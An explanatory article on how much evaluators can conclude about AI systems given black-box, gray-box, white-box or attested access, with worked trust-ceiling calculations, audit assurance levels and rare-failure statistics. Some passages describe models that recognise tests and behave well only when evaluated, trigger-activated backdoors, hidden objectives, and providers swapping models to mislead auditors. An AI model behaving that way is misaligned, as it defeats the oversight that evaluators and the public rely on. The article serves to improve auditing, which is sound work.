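# How Far an AI System Can Be Trusted, Given What an Evaluator Can Observe of It

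## What an evaluator can see of an AI system

An AI evaluation tests a claim about how an AI system behaves, such as that it refuses dangerous requests or treats all its users alike. The evaluator, the person or body that runs the test, may work inside or outside the company that built the system. Either way, what the evaluator can conclude depends on their access, meaning which parts of the system they can observe and which they can change. Research on AI audits distinguishes black-box, gray-box and white-box access, which range from seeing only the system's answers to working with its internal numbers. Confidential computing, a branch of computer security, adds attested access, which establishes what system is running. No single standard uses all four terms, and specialists still disagree about some of the boundaries between them.

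### One model, four evaluators

Suppose a company claims that its chat assistant answers factual questions the same way whatever the user's politics. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it panders to its user's views. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses political sycophancy to illustrate the difference an evaluator's access makes. Suppose also that four evaluators examine the company's assistant (the figures are invented).

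A black-box evaluator can type questions and read answers. If she asks 5,000 questions twice, once as a self-described conservative and once as a self-described liberal, and finds no pair of answers that differs in substance, she can report that result only for the kinds of questions she thought to write.

The gray-box evaluator also receives the reasoning the model writes before each answer and the probability it gave to each possible answer. He finds that the reasoning mentions the user's politics in 200 cases. In some of them, the probability of the flattering answer rises from 10% to 35%, which is not enough to make it the most likely answer but enough to worry him.

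The white-box evaluator has the model's files, so she can train a probe, a small classifier meant to predict the user's politics from the numbers inside the model as it processes a question. Casper and colleagues point out that if the probe failed, that would be stronger evidence against this kind of sycophancy than many good examples. A successful probe would be less conclusive, since a model can represent the user's politics without using them.

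The attested evaluator has a signed statement from the hardware in the company's data center showing that the model and code now serving customers are identical to the ones his colleagues tested. He therefore knows that their findings apply to the assistant people are using, not to an earlier or better-behaved version, but he doesn't know whether the assistant is sycophantic.

### The parts of a model

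The assistant runs on a language model, a type of neural network. A neural network is a long calculation in many layers. Its *weights* (or parameters) are the numbers that training sets and that the calculation then applies unchanged to every input. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) lists 671 billion weights for the language model DeepSeek-R1 and a trillion for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers that the network computes as a particular input passes through its layers, and they change with every word.

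At the end of the calculation the model assigns a score, called a logit, to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A standard formula turns the scores into *output probabilities*. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. With only three candidates and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Someone who sees only the text sees the pick. To estimate that 9% to within two percentage points from picks alone would take roughly 800 repeated queries, whereas an evaluator who receives the probabilities reads it off once.

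A *gradient* measures how sensitive an output is to a small change in the input or in the weights. Developers use gradients in training to decide which way to adjust each weight. Evaluators can use them to search for inputs that make the model fail, because the gradient indicates which changes to the input would make a bad answer more likely. Gradients are also used in fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. An evaluator can fine-tune a model to find out whether an ability that seems absent is dormant.

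Many recent models write *reasoning text*, or chain of thought, before their final answer. They produce it token by token like any other text, although it looks like a record of their computation. Whether it matches the computation that led to the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness, is an open question for each model.

All of these belong to the model. Customers use a *system*, which consists of the model, standing instructions (the system prompt), filters that block some inputs and outputs, tools such as web search, and the software that connects them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that when a system fails to answer a dangerous question, it may lack the knowledge, or its system prompt may forbid the answer. The surrounding software can also change performance considerably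 while the model stays the same. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe confusing a model with its system as an abstraction error, in which an auditor studies one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. Deeper access to the model does not prevent this error, because an evaluator who has only the weights may understand the model very well without ever having seen the filters through which customers reach it.

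### The four levels

Black-box access lets the evaluator only send inputs and see outputs. Gray-box access adds some internal information or control, such as raw reasoning text, output probabilities or a version with the safeguards removed. White-box access lets the evaluator read and work on the weights, activations and gradients. Attested access gives the evaluator cryptographic evidence of which model and code are running, whatever else they can see.

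| Access | What it reveals | Tests it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Test sets; attacks written by hand; automated searches that need only outputs; attacks developed on another model and tried on this one |
| Gray-box | In addition, some of: raw reasoning text, output probabilities, some activations, behavior without safeguards | In addition: monitoring of the reasoning; attacks guided by probabilities; comparison with and without safeguards; sometimes fine-tuning through an interface that hides the weights |
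| White-box | All weights, activations and gradients | In addition: gradient-based attacks; attacks that alter activations directly; probes and other study of the model's mechanisms; fine-tuning toward any objective |
| Attested | The identity of the running model and code | A check that the running system matches the evaluated one; no test of behavior |

Black-box, gray-box and white-box access are cumulative, so a white-box evaluator can do everything a black-box evaluator can. An evaluator can combine attested access with any of them, and might well have black-box access to a system whose identity they can verify cryptographically. Each level has a trust ceiling, which is the highest confidence in a claim that its evidence can justify, no matter how many tests the system passes.

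### Where the terms come from

Software testers used the color terms first. Black-box testers check a program against its specification without looking at the code. White-box testing, also called glass-box or clear-box testing, uses the code to choose inputs that exercise particular paths through it. Gray-box testers know part of the internal structure. The analogy with AI is imperfect because programmers write source code, and other programmers can usually read it and follow what it does. An evaluator who has all of a neural network's weights, which nobody wrote, still needs probes and other tools to learn anything about the network's behavior.

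Casper and colleagues took the three terms from software and security testing and defined them for AI audits. They observed that outside audits of the leading models had until then relied mainly on black-box access. Their paper matches each technique to a form of access and adds two categories of access. The first is *de facto white-box* access, in which an evaluator can run any process on a model through an interface but cannot copy its weights. This addresses the developer's worry about theft and keeps most of what white-box access allows.

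The other addition is outside-the-box access, which covers information about how the developer built the system and how people use it, such as documents, training data, code and the results of internal tests. Other work also includes interviews with staff. This access is separate from the black-to-white scale, since an evaluator can have plenty of it without any special access to the model, or have the weights and none of it. Casper and colleagues say it helps evaluators design better tests, gives them clues about where to look, and lets them trace a fault to its source. They cite dataset audits that found hateful and child-abuse-related material in widely used training sets by reading the data, not by questioning a model.

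The vocabulary has not settled since. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI systems after an incident, starts from what a business can access when it uses someone else's model. Its grey-box investigator therefore has logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but cannot see the model's internals. Four works classify the same materials as follows.

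| Material | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | *AI Forensics* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning text | Not placed | Black-box | Gray-box | Not placed |
| Version without safety training | Not placed | Black-box | Outside-the-box | Not placed |
| Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | White-box | Gray-box | Outside-the-box | Not placed |
| Training data | Outside-the-box | Graded separately | Outside-the-box | White-box |
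| Logs, system prompts and similar records | Outside-the-box | Graded separately | Outside-the-box | Gray-box |

Stephen Casper is an author of three of these four works, so the disagreement isn't simply between rival camps. Some of it reflects differences in purpose. Charnock and colleagues classify reasoning text as black-box because an evaluator can read it when querying a model. The argument for calling it gray-box is that ordinary users of many commercial models never see it, so a developer has to decide to share it. It helps readers of an evaluation report to look for a list of what the evaluator had access to, because the color label alone may not convey it.

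### Grading access and information together

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a scale of how much access outside evaluators have to an AI system. They wanted to define the "appropriate" access that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for but doesn't specify. Each of the scale's three levels combines access to the model, access to information about it, and the time allowed.

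AL1 is black-box access in the authors' broad sense, which includes raw reasoning text and versions of the model without safety training. It also provides modest information, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards, and lasts at least 20 business days. AL2 adds output probabilities, control over how the software picks tokens, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and a detailed account of how the developer ran its internal tests. AL3 adds full access to activations and gradients, a detailed breakdown of the training data, complete internal reports, and more than 20 business days. In the authors' reading of the code, the three levels correspond, in order, to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods.

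A single label for an evaluator's access is convenient for a regulator, but it works only when the aspects of access are all high or all low together. An evaluator with full access to the weights but no documents does not fit clearly at any level. Charnock and colleagues accept that companies may give different levels of access on different aspects, and they judge that one aspect does not appear to substitute for another. For example, a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers, remains very hard to find from outputs even for someone who has the whole training set.

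Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested a related question by experiment. They divided access more finely, starting with the output, then adding the logits, then the hidden layers one at a time from the output inward. At each step they also varied the number of queries and the size of the auditing probe. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating how differently a small classifier treated two groups, but access was decisive for catching a developer manipulating the evidence. Whether more testing can make up for shallow access therefore seems to depend on the claim being tested, which is a reason to report each resource separately. They did not vary documents or time, however, so the result does not directly contradict Charnock and colleagues.

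### A different question

Attested access comes from work on protecting computations from the owner of the machine they run on. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, can sign a statement of what it is running, and a verifier can check the signature remotely. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents* (2026) describes the signed statement as proof that a program is running as expected, for a verifier who cannot inspect the machine.

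Audit research mostly studies how a given model behaves. Attestation addresses whether the model being served to users is that same model, which ordinary testing is poor at establishing. According to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), red-team evaluations, in which testers attack a system to expose its faults, cannot verify that a provider is serving the expected version. Brundage and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about statistical signatures, patterns in a model's behavior that an auditor could compare between the audited and the deployed model. They also report that providers under heavy load sometimes swap in weaker or compressed models without telling evaluators.

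Brundage and colleagues also come closest to putting all four kinds of access into one scheme. Their AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1 to AAL-4, adding white-box access at AAL-3 and hardware attestation at AAL-4. But these levels grade the assurance from an audit of a whole company, including its staff and data centers, and they reserve attestation for audits that must withstand deliberate deception. Attestation itself does not require white-box access. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes it for cases where the developer will not share the weights.

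### Hard cases

Many developers publish a model's weights without its training data. An evaluator who downloads such an *open-weight* model has white-box access but very little outside-the-box information. Under the definition in *AI Forensics*, which counts training data as part of white-box access, the same evaluator would not have white-box access. Without the training data, the evaluator can search the model for a backdoor but cannot look for the examples that planted it. They also cannot check whether the questions in a public test appeared in training, which would inflate the score. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with both weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not. Because the successful team had both, that comparison alone can't show how much the weights contributed. An evaluator who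 downloads a model knows which weights they tested, but not whether a company that sells access to "the same" model runs those weights unaltered.

A summarized chain of thought looks like gray-box access but is better classed as black-box, because the summary is another output and the evaluator cannot know what it leaves out. In the sycophancy example, it might omit the sentence in which the model remarks on the user's politics. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* reports that, among 2025 models, OpenAI's GPT-5 returned only an after-the-fact summary of its reasoning and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also returned summaries, while DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking returned the raw text. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that outsiders also need the raw traces to reproduce a company's scores for how readable or faithful its model's reasoning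 is. The restriction already affects research. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) confines its main analyses to models with visible reasoning wherever such models existed, and covers closed models with hidden reasoning in additional experiments.

Gray-box access falls in between. For example, OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluation organization, rate-limited access to the internal reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. This counts as gray-box access because the evaluators read the real text, though the limit on volume makes rare events harder to find. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends building on this precedent.

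The most awkward case is a developer that runs the evaluator's white-box tests and reports the results. Suppose the white-box evaluator from the earlier example never receives the model's files. Instead, she sends her probe to the company, which later tells her that it found nothing. Casper and colleagues describe a similar proposal, in which evaluators develop their tests on a mock version of the model and then submit them to run on the real one. She has de facto white-box access if the interface runs her code on the real model and returns the unedited output. But if the company's staff run the code and write up the outcome, she has their testimony about a white-box test, which is outside-the-box information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates self-reported evaluations as providing "very little confidence" on their own.

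Goyal and colleagues simulated a simple form of the deception an evaluator should worry about. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and used a probe to judge whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. The layers closest to the input were the most useful for telling the two apart. This result may not carry over to language models, and even if it does, an evaluator who has only an emailed conclusion has no layers to examine.

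One remedy is for the evaluator to work on site at the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that evaluators could then cross-check a developer's evidence instead of relying on the documents it chose to share. Another is to have hardware certify the run. In the protocol of *Attestable Audits*, the developer's model and the evaluator's code and data all go into a trusted execution environment, which runs the test and signs the result. The proposal concerns benchmarks, but a probe could in principle run the same way, and the evaluator would then have good evidence of a white-box result without seeing the weights. She still couldn't follow up on anything odd in that result unless the company agreed to another run.

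## What a trust ceiling is and how to calculate one

The black-box evaluator who found no political slant in 5,000 pairs of questions would learn little from another 5,000 if the assistant slants its answers only in situations she cannot create. Her trust ceiling is the confidence she could justify if the assistant passed every test her access allows. It depends on how likely the fault was before testing and how likely the best available testing was to expose it.

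### A limit on confidence in one claim

A trust ceiling applies to a stated claim about a system, not to the system as a whole. Suppose a company claims that its assistant refuses all 500 dangerous requests on a fixed list. An evaluator with black-box access can send each request several times and come close to certainty about the claim. If the company instead claims that no phrase switches off the refusals, the same evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of possible phrases. Her ceiling for this claim is much lower, even though the assistant and her access to it are the same.

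The claim also has to name the configuration it covers, since the model is only one part of the system. This matters especially for AI agents, which take actions through software tools. According to Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026), how well an evaluator can tell whether an agent stays within its boundaries depends on how much of the agent they can observe.

An evaluator can work out a trust ceiling before running any tests, because it depends on what the tests can reveal, not on their results. A trust score, which is easily confused with a ceiling, summarizes the evidence so far and usually rises as a system does well.

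A ceiling also differs from a prior, which is the evaluator's estimate before any testing. The calculation starts from the prior and raises confidence as far as the evaluator's access permits. If the tests can reveal nothing, the ceiling equals the prior.

Whether to let an AI system act unsupervised depends on the stakes as well as on confidence in the system. Suppose a company would gain 10 units by letting its assistant issue refunds unsupervised, but would lose 1,000 if the assistant has a certain hidden behavior. On average, the company comes out ahead only if the chance of that behavior is below 1%. If the trust ceiling is 96.9%, the chance is at least 3.1% however well the tests go, so testing at that level of access can't justify letting the assistant issue refunds unsupervised. The company would have to give the evaluator deeper access or reduce the stakes, for instance by limiting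 the size of refunds.

### The formula

Let p be the prior probability that the system has the hidden behavior. Let d, the detection power, be the probability that the best possible tests at a given access level expose the behavior if the system has it. Assume for now that the tests never raise a false alarm.

In an illustrative case, 5% of 1,000 systems have the behavior, and testing has d = 0.4. The tests expose 20 of the 50 faulty systems and miss the other 30. All 950 sound systems pass, so 980 systems pass in total. An evaluator who knows only that a system passed can therefore be 96.9% confident that it is sound (950/980).

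The general form comes from Bayes' theorem. A sound system passes with probability 1 and a faulty one with probability 1 − d, so the probability that a system is sound, given that it passed everything, is

C = (1 − p) / [(1 − p) + p(1 − d)] = (1 − p) / (1 − pd)

With p still at 5%, raising d to 0.9 gives C = 0.95/0.955, or 99.5%. With d = 0, the ceiling is 95%, which is the prior. Only d = 1 would allow certainty. These values of d don't measure what black-box or white-box testing can achieve.

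In terms of odds, passing every test multiplies the odds that a system is sound by 1/(1 − d). An evaluator who starts at 19 to 1 (95%) moves to about 32 to 1 if d = 0.4 and to 190 to 1 if d = 0.9. To get from 95% to 99%, she needs a detection power of about 0.81, and to reach 99.9% she needs about 0.98.

False alarms lower the confidence that a pass justifies. If a tenth of sound systems also failed the tests, a pass at d = 0.4 would justify 96.6% confidence instead of 96.9%, because passing would distinguish sound systems from faulty ones slightly less well. The formula leaves out false alarms so that C is a true upper limit for a given d. It also assumes that the system in use is the one the evaluator tested, and any doubt about that lowers confidence further.

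The limit applies only to evidence for the claim. If an evaluator with even the shallowest access sees the hidden behavior once and can rule out a false alarm, she knows the claim is false. Deeper access would help her explain the fault, but she doesn't need it to reject the claim.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) measured something close to both quantities for a scanner of agent skills, the third-party add-ons that give an agent new abilities. The benchmark had 270 malicious skills and 270 harmless ones. The scanner flagged no harmless skills, and the reported accuracy figures imply that it caught 250 of the malicious ones, which gives a d of about 0.93.

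Bhardwaj cites two surveys for the prior. Koi Security identified 341 malicious skills (11.9%) among the 2,857 then listed on the marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. A scan of 98,380 skills across several platforms confirmed 157 as malicious (0.16%). The risk that remains after a clean scan therefore depends heavily on where the skill came from. If the scanner performs as well on real skills as on the benchmark, a skill that passes has about a 1 in 100 chance of being malicious at the first rate and about a 1 in 8,400 chance at the second.

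This d was measured on malicious skills that came from known attacks, so a new kind of attack might get past the scanner far more often. Bhardwaj quotes a warning in the documentation of a rival scanner from Cisco: "no findings does not mean no risk".

### Why repeating tests may not raise the ceiling

An evaluator can compensate for a weak test by running it many times, if each run has an independent chance of catching the fault. If that chance is 20%, ten runs would all miss the fault about 11% of the time.

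Suppose instead that the hidden behavior takes one of two forms. In 40% of faulty systems, it appears under ordinary questioning, and each run has a 50% chance of catching it. In the other 60%, it appears only under conditions that the tests never create. A single run still catches 20% of faulty systems, but repeated runs can never catch more than 40%. The table gives the confidence that passing would justify in each case, with p = 5%.

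| Runs passed | If every run is an independent chance | If 60% of cases lie in a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| 2 | 96.7% | 96.4% |
| 5 | 98.3% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 96.9% |
| 50 | Above 99.99% | 96.9% |

After one run, the two evaluators would report the same confidence. After fifty, the one who wrongly assumed independence would be almost certain that the fault was absent, while the evidence would still leave about a 3% chance of it. The evaluators can't tell from the test results alone which column they are in, because both have seen only passes.

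Shared blind spots are a realistic worry for AI models. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, argues that without reliable detection of deception it is hard to trust that a model's behavior in evaluations reflects its true dispositions. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, might behave well in every test because it recognizes each one as a test. A model that misbehaves only in response to a particular trigger would pass every test that lacks the trigger.

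Adding a different kind of test raises the ceiling only to the extent that it catches cases the other tests miss. Suppose output tests have d = 0.4 and a probe of the model's activations has d = 0.5. If the probe catches everything the output tests catch, plus some other cases, the combined detection power is 0.5 and the ceiling is 97.4%. If the two methods catch entirely different cases, the combined power is 0.9 and the ceiling is 99.5%. If their misses are independent, the combined power is 0.7 and the ceiling is 98.4%.

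Bhardwaj reports complete overlap between a scanner's two methods, a search for known malicious patterns and an analysis of information flow through a skill. On the benchmark, the flow analysis caught no skill that the pattern search had missed, so it did not raise the detection rate. (In the introduction, Bhardwaj still credits the combination with extra detections, which is hard to reconcile with this result.) Anyone who treated the methods as independent would have placed too much trust in a skill that passed both.

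### Taking the lower of score and ceiling

Scores based on track records are prone to the same error. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next trial will succeed, after n successes and no failures, as (n + 1)/(n + 2). For an agent that has completed 500 tasks without incident, that is 99.8%. This may be a fair estimate of the chance that the next ordinary task will go well, but it isn't the probability that the agent has no hidden behavior, because ordinary tasks may never have triggered such behavior.

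A simple safeguard is to report

trust = the lower of score and ceiling

If the ceiling for the claim that an agent has no hidden behavior is 96.9%, trust in that claim is 96.9% after 500 clean tasks and still 96.9% after 50,000. An agent whose poor record gives it a score of 90% stays at 90%, since good access doesn't make up for bad results. The rule only works if the score and the ceiling are probabilities of the same kind. A rating of 870 points can't be compared with 96.9% unless someone has converted it to such a probability.

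Several companies sell or publish numerical trust scores for agents. Vorion, which develops software for governing agents, rates them from 0 to 1,000 and sorts them into eight tiers, from T0 (an isolated sandbox) to T7 (full autonomy). Agents start low and gain points for completed tasks. The score has five weighted dimensions. One of them, assurance confidence, is how confident the assessors are in their own assessment, and it has a weight of 0.15. If the score is a plain weighted sum, an agent with full marks on the other four dimensions and zero for assurance confidence would score 850, which falls in T5, a tier that allows "minimal oversight". Weighting therefore lets strong results elsewhere make up for what the assessors don't know, which a trust ceiling would not allow.

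Vorion takes observability into account in other ways. Its BASIS standard lists 23 trust factors, and observability is one of the three it requires from T1 upward. Its server software returns an "observation tier" along with an agent's score. But the public documentation for these packages gives no maximum score for each level of access. It describes penalties for failure that grow with an agent's tier, from a factor of 3 at T0 to 10 at T7. Heavier penalties make a score fall faster after a failure, but they can't affect a hidden behavior that has not yet appeared. Vorion has also withdrawn several of the packages pending an intellectual-property review, so the scheme is better read as a design than as a tested product.

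Other designs draw these distinctions differently. VaryOn, another vendor, describes a scheme in which a bad finding on certain dimensions can cap the total score, so that strength elsewhere cannot hide a critical risk. Shallow access does not trigger that cap. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), an individual proposal posted with the internet standards body IETF, gives each agent a behavioral score and a separate tier that reflects how its identity was verified. Under *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), the June draft of that proposal, an agent may have a high score even if nobody has cryptographically verified its affiliation. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a framework that converts sustained scores into four tiers of autonomy, which makes the score a basis for permissions. None of these vendor descriptions includes evidence that a given score predicts a given rate of hidden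 faults.

Bhardwaj also proposes a trust score for skills, with a proof that additional positive evidence never lowers it. This property still holds when the minimum rule imposes a ceiling, because once trust reaches the ceiling, more positive evidence has no effect on it.

### AI Assurance Levels

Auditors have long stated how much assurance an audit provides, usually in words. In other industries, they distinguish "limited" assurance from "reasonable" assurance, which implies more confidence. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels that extend this practice to audits of AI companies. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

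| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | What the auditor can claim | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with reasoning text and logits; control over safety filters; a few internal documents | No glaring problems in the system examined | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
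| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Gray-box access to key systems; safety documents; samples of logs and training data; staff interviews | A conclusion based mainly on direct evidence, not the company's word | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | A conclusion that is highly likely to be true | Tampered monitoring; collusion; compromised hardware suppliers |
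| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | In addition, hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | A conclusion that holds even against a well-funded effort to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

These levels don't correspond exactly to black-box, gray-box, white-box and attested access. An AAL-1 auditor receives reasoning text and logits, so she already has gray-box access in the sense used earlier, although the paper calls her access black-box. The levels also differ in the auditors' time, staffing and independence. In a few months, an AAL-2 auditor might find faults that someone with the same access would miss in three weeks.

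Brundage and colleagues attach no probabilities to the levels, but the assumptions they list can be translated into a detection power. At AAL-2, for example, auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Suppose that half the ways a hidden behavior could be present involve deliberate concealment, and that an AAL-2 audit would catch none of the concealed cases and 90% of the rest (again, illustrative figures). The overall d is then 0.45, and with p = 5% the ceiling is 97.2%. An evaluator who ignored the assumption would have used d = 0.9 and reported 99.5%.

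An assurance level describes confidence in a conclusion, favorable or not, so an audit could find with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A buyer who sees only "AAL-3" on a certificate can tell how thorough the audit was but still needs its findings to judge the safeguards.

In January the authors thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of 2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4, which was not yet feasible, in late 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. By their account, the audits that are realistic in the near term cannot rule out deliberate deception by the company being audited.

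A company can also keep an audit shallow by refusing access. If it refuses without good justification, Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an adverse inference, as established standards for financial audits provide, with a fair process for settling disputes. This goes further than a ceiling, which only denies the company credit for tests that nobody could run. With an adverse inference, the evaluator also treats the refusal as evidence and raises p. If a refusal moved her prior from 5% to 10%, a perfect result on tests with d = 0.4 would justify 93.8% trust, less than the 95% she had before the audit.

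### Are ceilings arbitrary?

Critics can fairly object that nobody knows p or d for the behaviors that matter most, so any result calculated from guesses at them is also a guess. The next table shows how much the result depends on those guesses.

| Prior probability of the behavior | d = 0 | d = 0.4 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 5% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.95% |
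| 20% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 62.5% | 90.9% | 99.0% |

Someone who starts out thinking a hidden behavior is 50% likely will be less confident that it is absent after excellent testing (90.9%) than someone who starts at 1% and does no testing (99.0%). A company that chooses its own prior can therefore get almost any ceiling it wants.

The best remedy is to report d, or the factor 1/(1 − d), separately and let readers supply their own prior, p. Two people who disagree about p can agree that a set of tests multiplies the odds by ten. They will also rank access levels in the same order, because a higher d gives a higher ceiling for any prior between 0 and 1.

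Researchers can estimate d by planting known faults in models and counting how many an audit team finds, as in the auditing game mentioned earlier. If a team found 12 of 20, the estimate would be 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.36 to 0.81. With p = 5%, the ceiling would be between 96.7% and 99.0%, so reporting a single figure to one decimal place would be misleading. The interval also accounts only for sampling error. Faults that arise naturally in training, or that someone has carefully hidden, may be harder to find than planted ones.

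So the objection is right that ceilings for frontier models can't be precise, but that isn't a reason to do without ceilings. A customer who reads "the auditors found no problems" and goes ahead has also judged how likely problems were and how well the auditors could detect them. Writing down p and d lets other people dispute that judgment.

A single number can also hide many claims. Suppose a safe deployment requires ten separate claims to be true, and an evaluator is 99% confident in each. Her confidence that all ten hold can't exceed 99%, and it could be as low as 90% if no two claims would fail in the same circumstances. This is a good reason to publish a ceiling for each claim rather than an average. If a summary is unavoidable, the lowest ceiling is safer to report than the mean, because confidence in the whole set can't exceed the lowest ceiling and may well be below it.

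The minimum rule discards evidence by capping scores at C. If C is 96.9%, agents with scores of 97% and 99.8% both end up at 96.9%, even though one may have a much longer clean record. A proper Bayesian calculation would use all the evidence and need no cap. If it modeled the shared blind spots, it would never go above C on the basis of tests that C already takes into account. Most scores don't model those blind spots, so the cap is useful as a crude correction for a known error. An evaluator loses nothing by publishing the uncapped score next to the capped one.

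The complaint is stronger when the clean record comes from real use. An agent in use meets conditions that its evaluators never thought to simulate, so its record may expose faults that their tests could not. If the evaluator estimated d from pre-release tests alone, her ceiling is too low for an agent with a year of closely monitored service, and she should recalculate d with the monitoring included. How much d should rise depends on whether anyone would have noticed the behavior when it occurred.

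## Black-box access: what testing outputs can establish

Black-box access is often enough to show that a system can fail, because one confirmed failure refutes the claim that it cannot. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports an audit of a widely deployed language model that runs on users' devices. Using only the public interface, the auditors found that the model confidently made up answers when it should have been cautious and refused too often when caution was unnecessary. They released their code and test items so that others could check the results.

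Black-box tests can also prove that an ability exists. If a developer says its model can't solve a certain kind of problem and the model solves one, the developer is wrong. The evaluator first has to rule out a lucky guess, a memorized answer and a grading mistake, which she can usually do by asking new versions of the question.

Tests that find no failures are harder to interpret. Language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal on one try may get a harmful answer on another. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes tests that repeated the same prompts many times. Estimated failure rates were near zero after a few samples and settled at higher values only after many more. Even at temperature zero, the setting that minimizes randomness, about 5.5% of responses were failures. An evaluator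 who tries each prompt once can easily miss failures that users will encounter.

### The rule of three

How much can a run of clean tests establish? Let r be the true failure rate and n the number of independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives

r ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers know this as the rule of three, from a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

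If an AI system completes 3,000 trials without failing, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% would still produce 10,000 failures in ten million uses.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures still possible in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
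| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The last column multiplies the rate by the number of uses, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends for comparing models. A rate that sounds negligible in a test report may not be negligible for a popular product. To lower the limit to one expected failure, the evaluator would need more failure-free trials than the product has uses.

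The 95% describes the testing procedure. If the true rate were 0.1%, about one in twenty runs of 3,000 trials would show no failures by chance. The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* cautions against using such limits in further calculations, because their pessimism compounds. An evaluator who adds up the limits for ten different failures gets a total that assumes all ten sets of tests missed failures by chance.

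The rule also shows how quickly detection power falls as a behavior becomes rarer. 3,000 random trials have a detection power of 0.95 against a behavior that appears in 1 of every 1,000 uses, 0.26 if it appears in 1 of every 10,000, and 0.003 if it appears in one of every million. If the evaluator starts with a 5% prior that the system has the behavior, a clean run would justify 99.7%, 96.2% and 95.0% confidence, respectively, that it does not. The last figure is almost the same as the 95% confidence the evaluator had before testing.

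Three thousand rewordings of thirty questions would not be 3,000 independent trials. The evaluator must also decide what counts as a failure. In *Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, 6.10% of the answers from GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, were gibberish, while Google's Gemma produced almost none but answered 14.14% of the time when it should have refused. Counting gibberish as a failure therefore worsens GPT-OSS's score but barely changes Gemma's.

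### Forecasting failures too rare to see

An evaluator can learn more from the same prompts by measuring how likely each one is to produce a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this a prompt's elicitation probability, the share of sampled answers that show the behavior. A prompt with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will look safe in almost any test, but a failure can become likely across many such prompts.

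Their method extrapolates from the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. In the tail of the distribution, the negative logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In an invented example, the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million and the worst in 1,000 has 1 in 10,000, so the negative logarithm falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 4.1, so the worst prompt in 100,000 should produce the behavior about 1.7% of the time.

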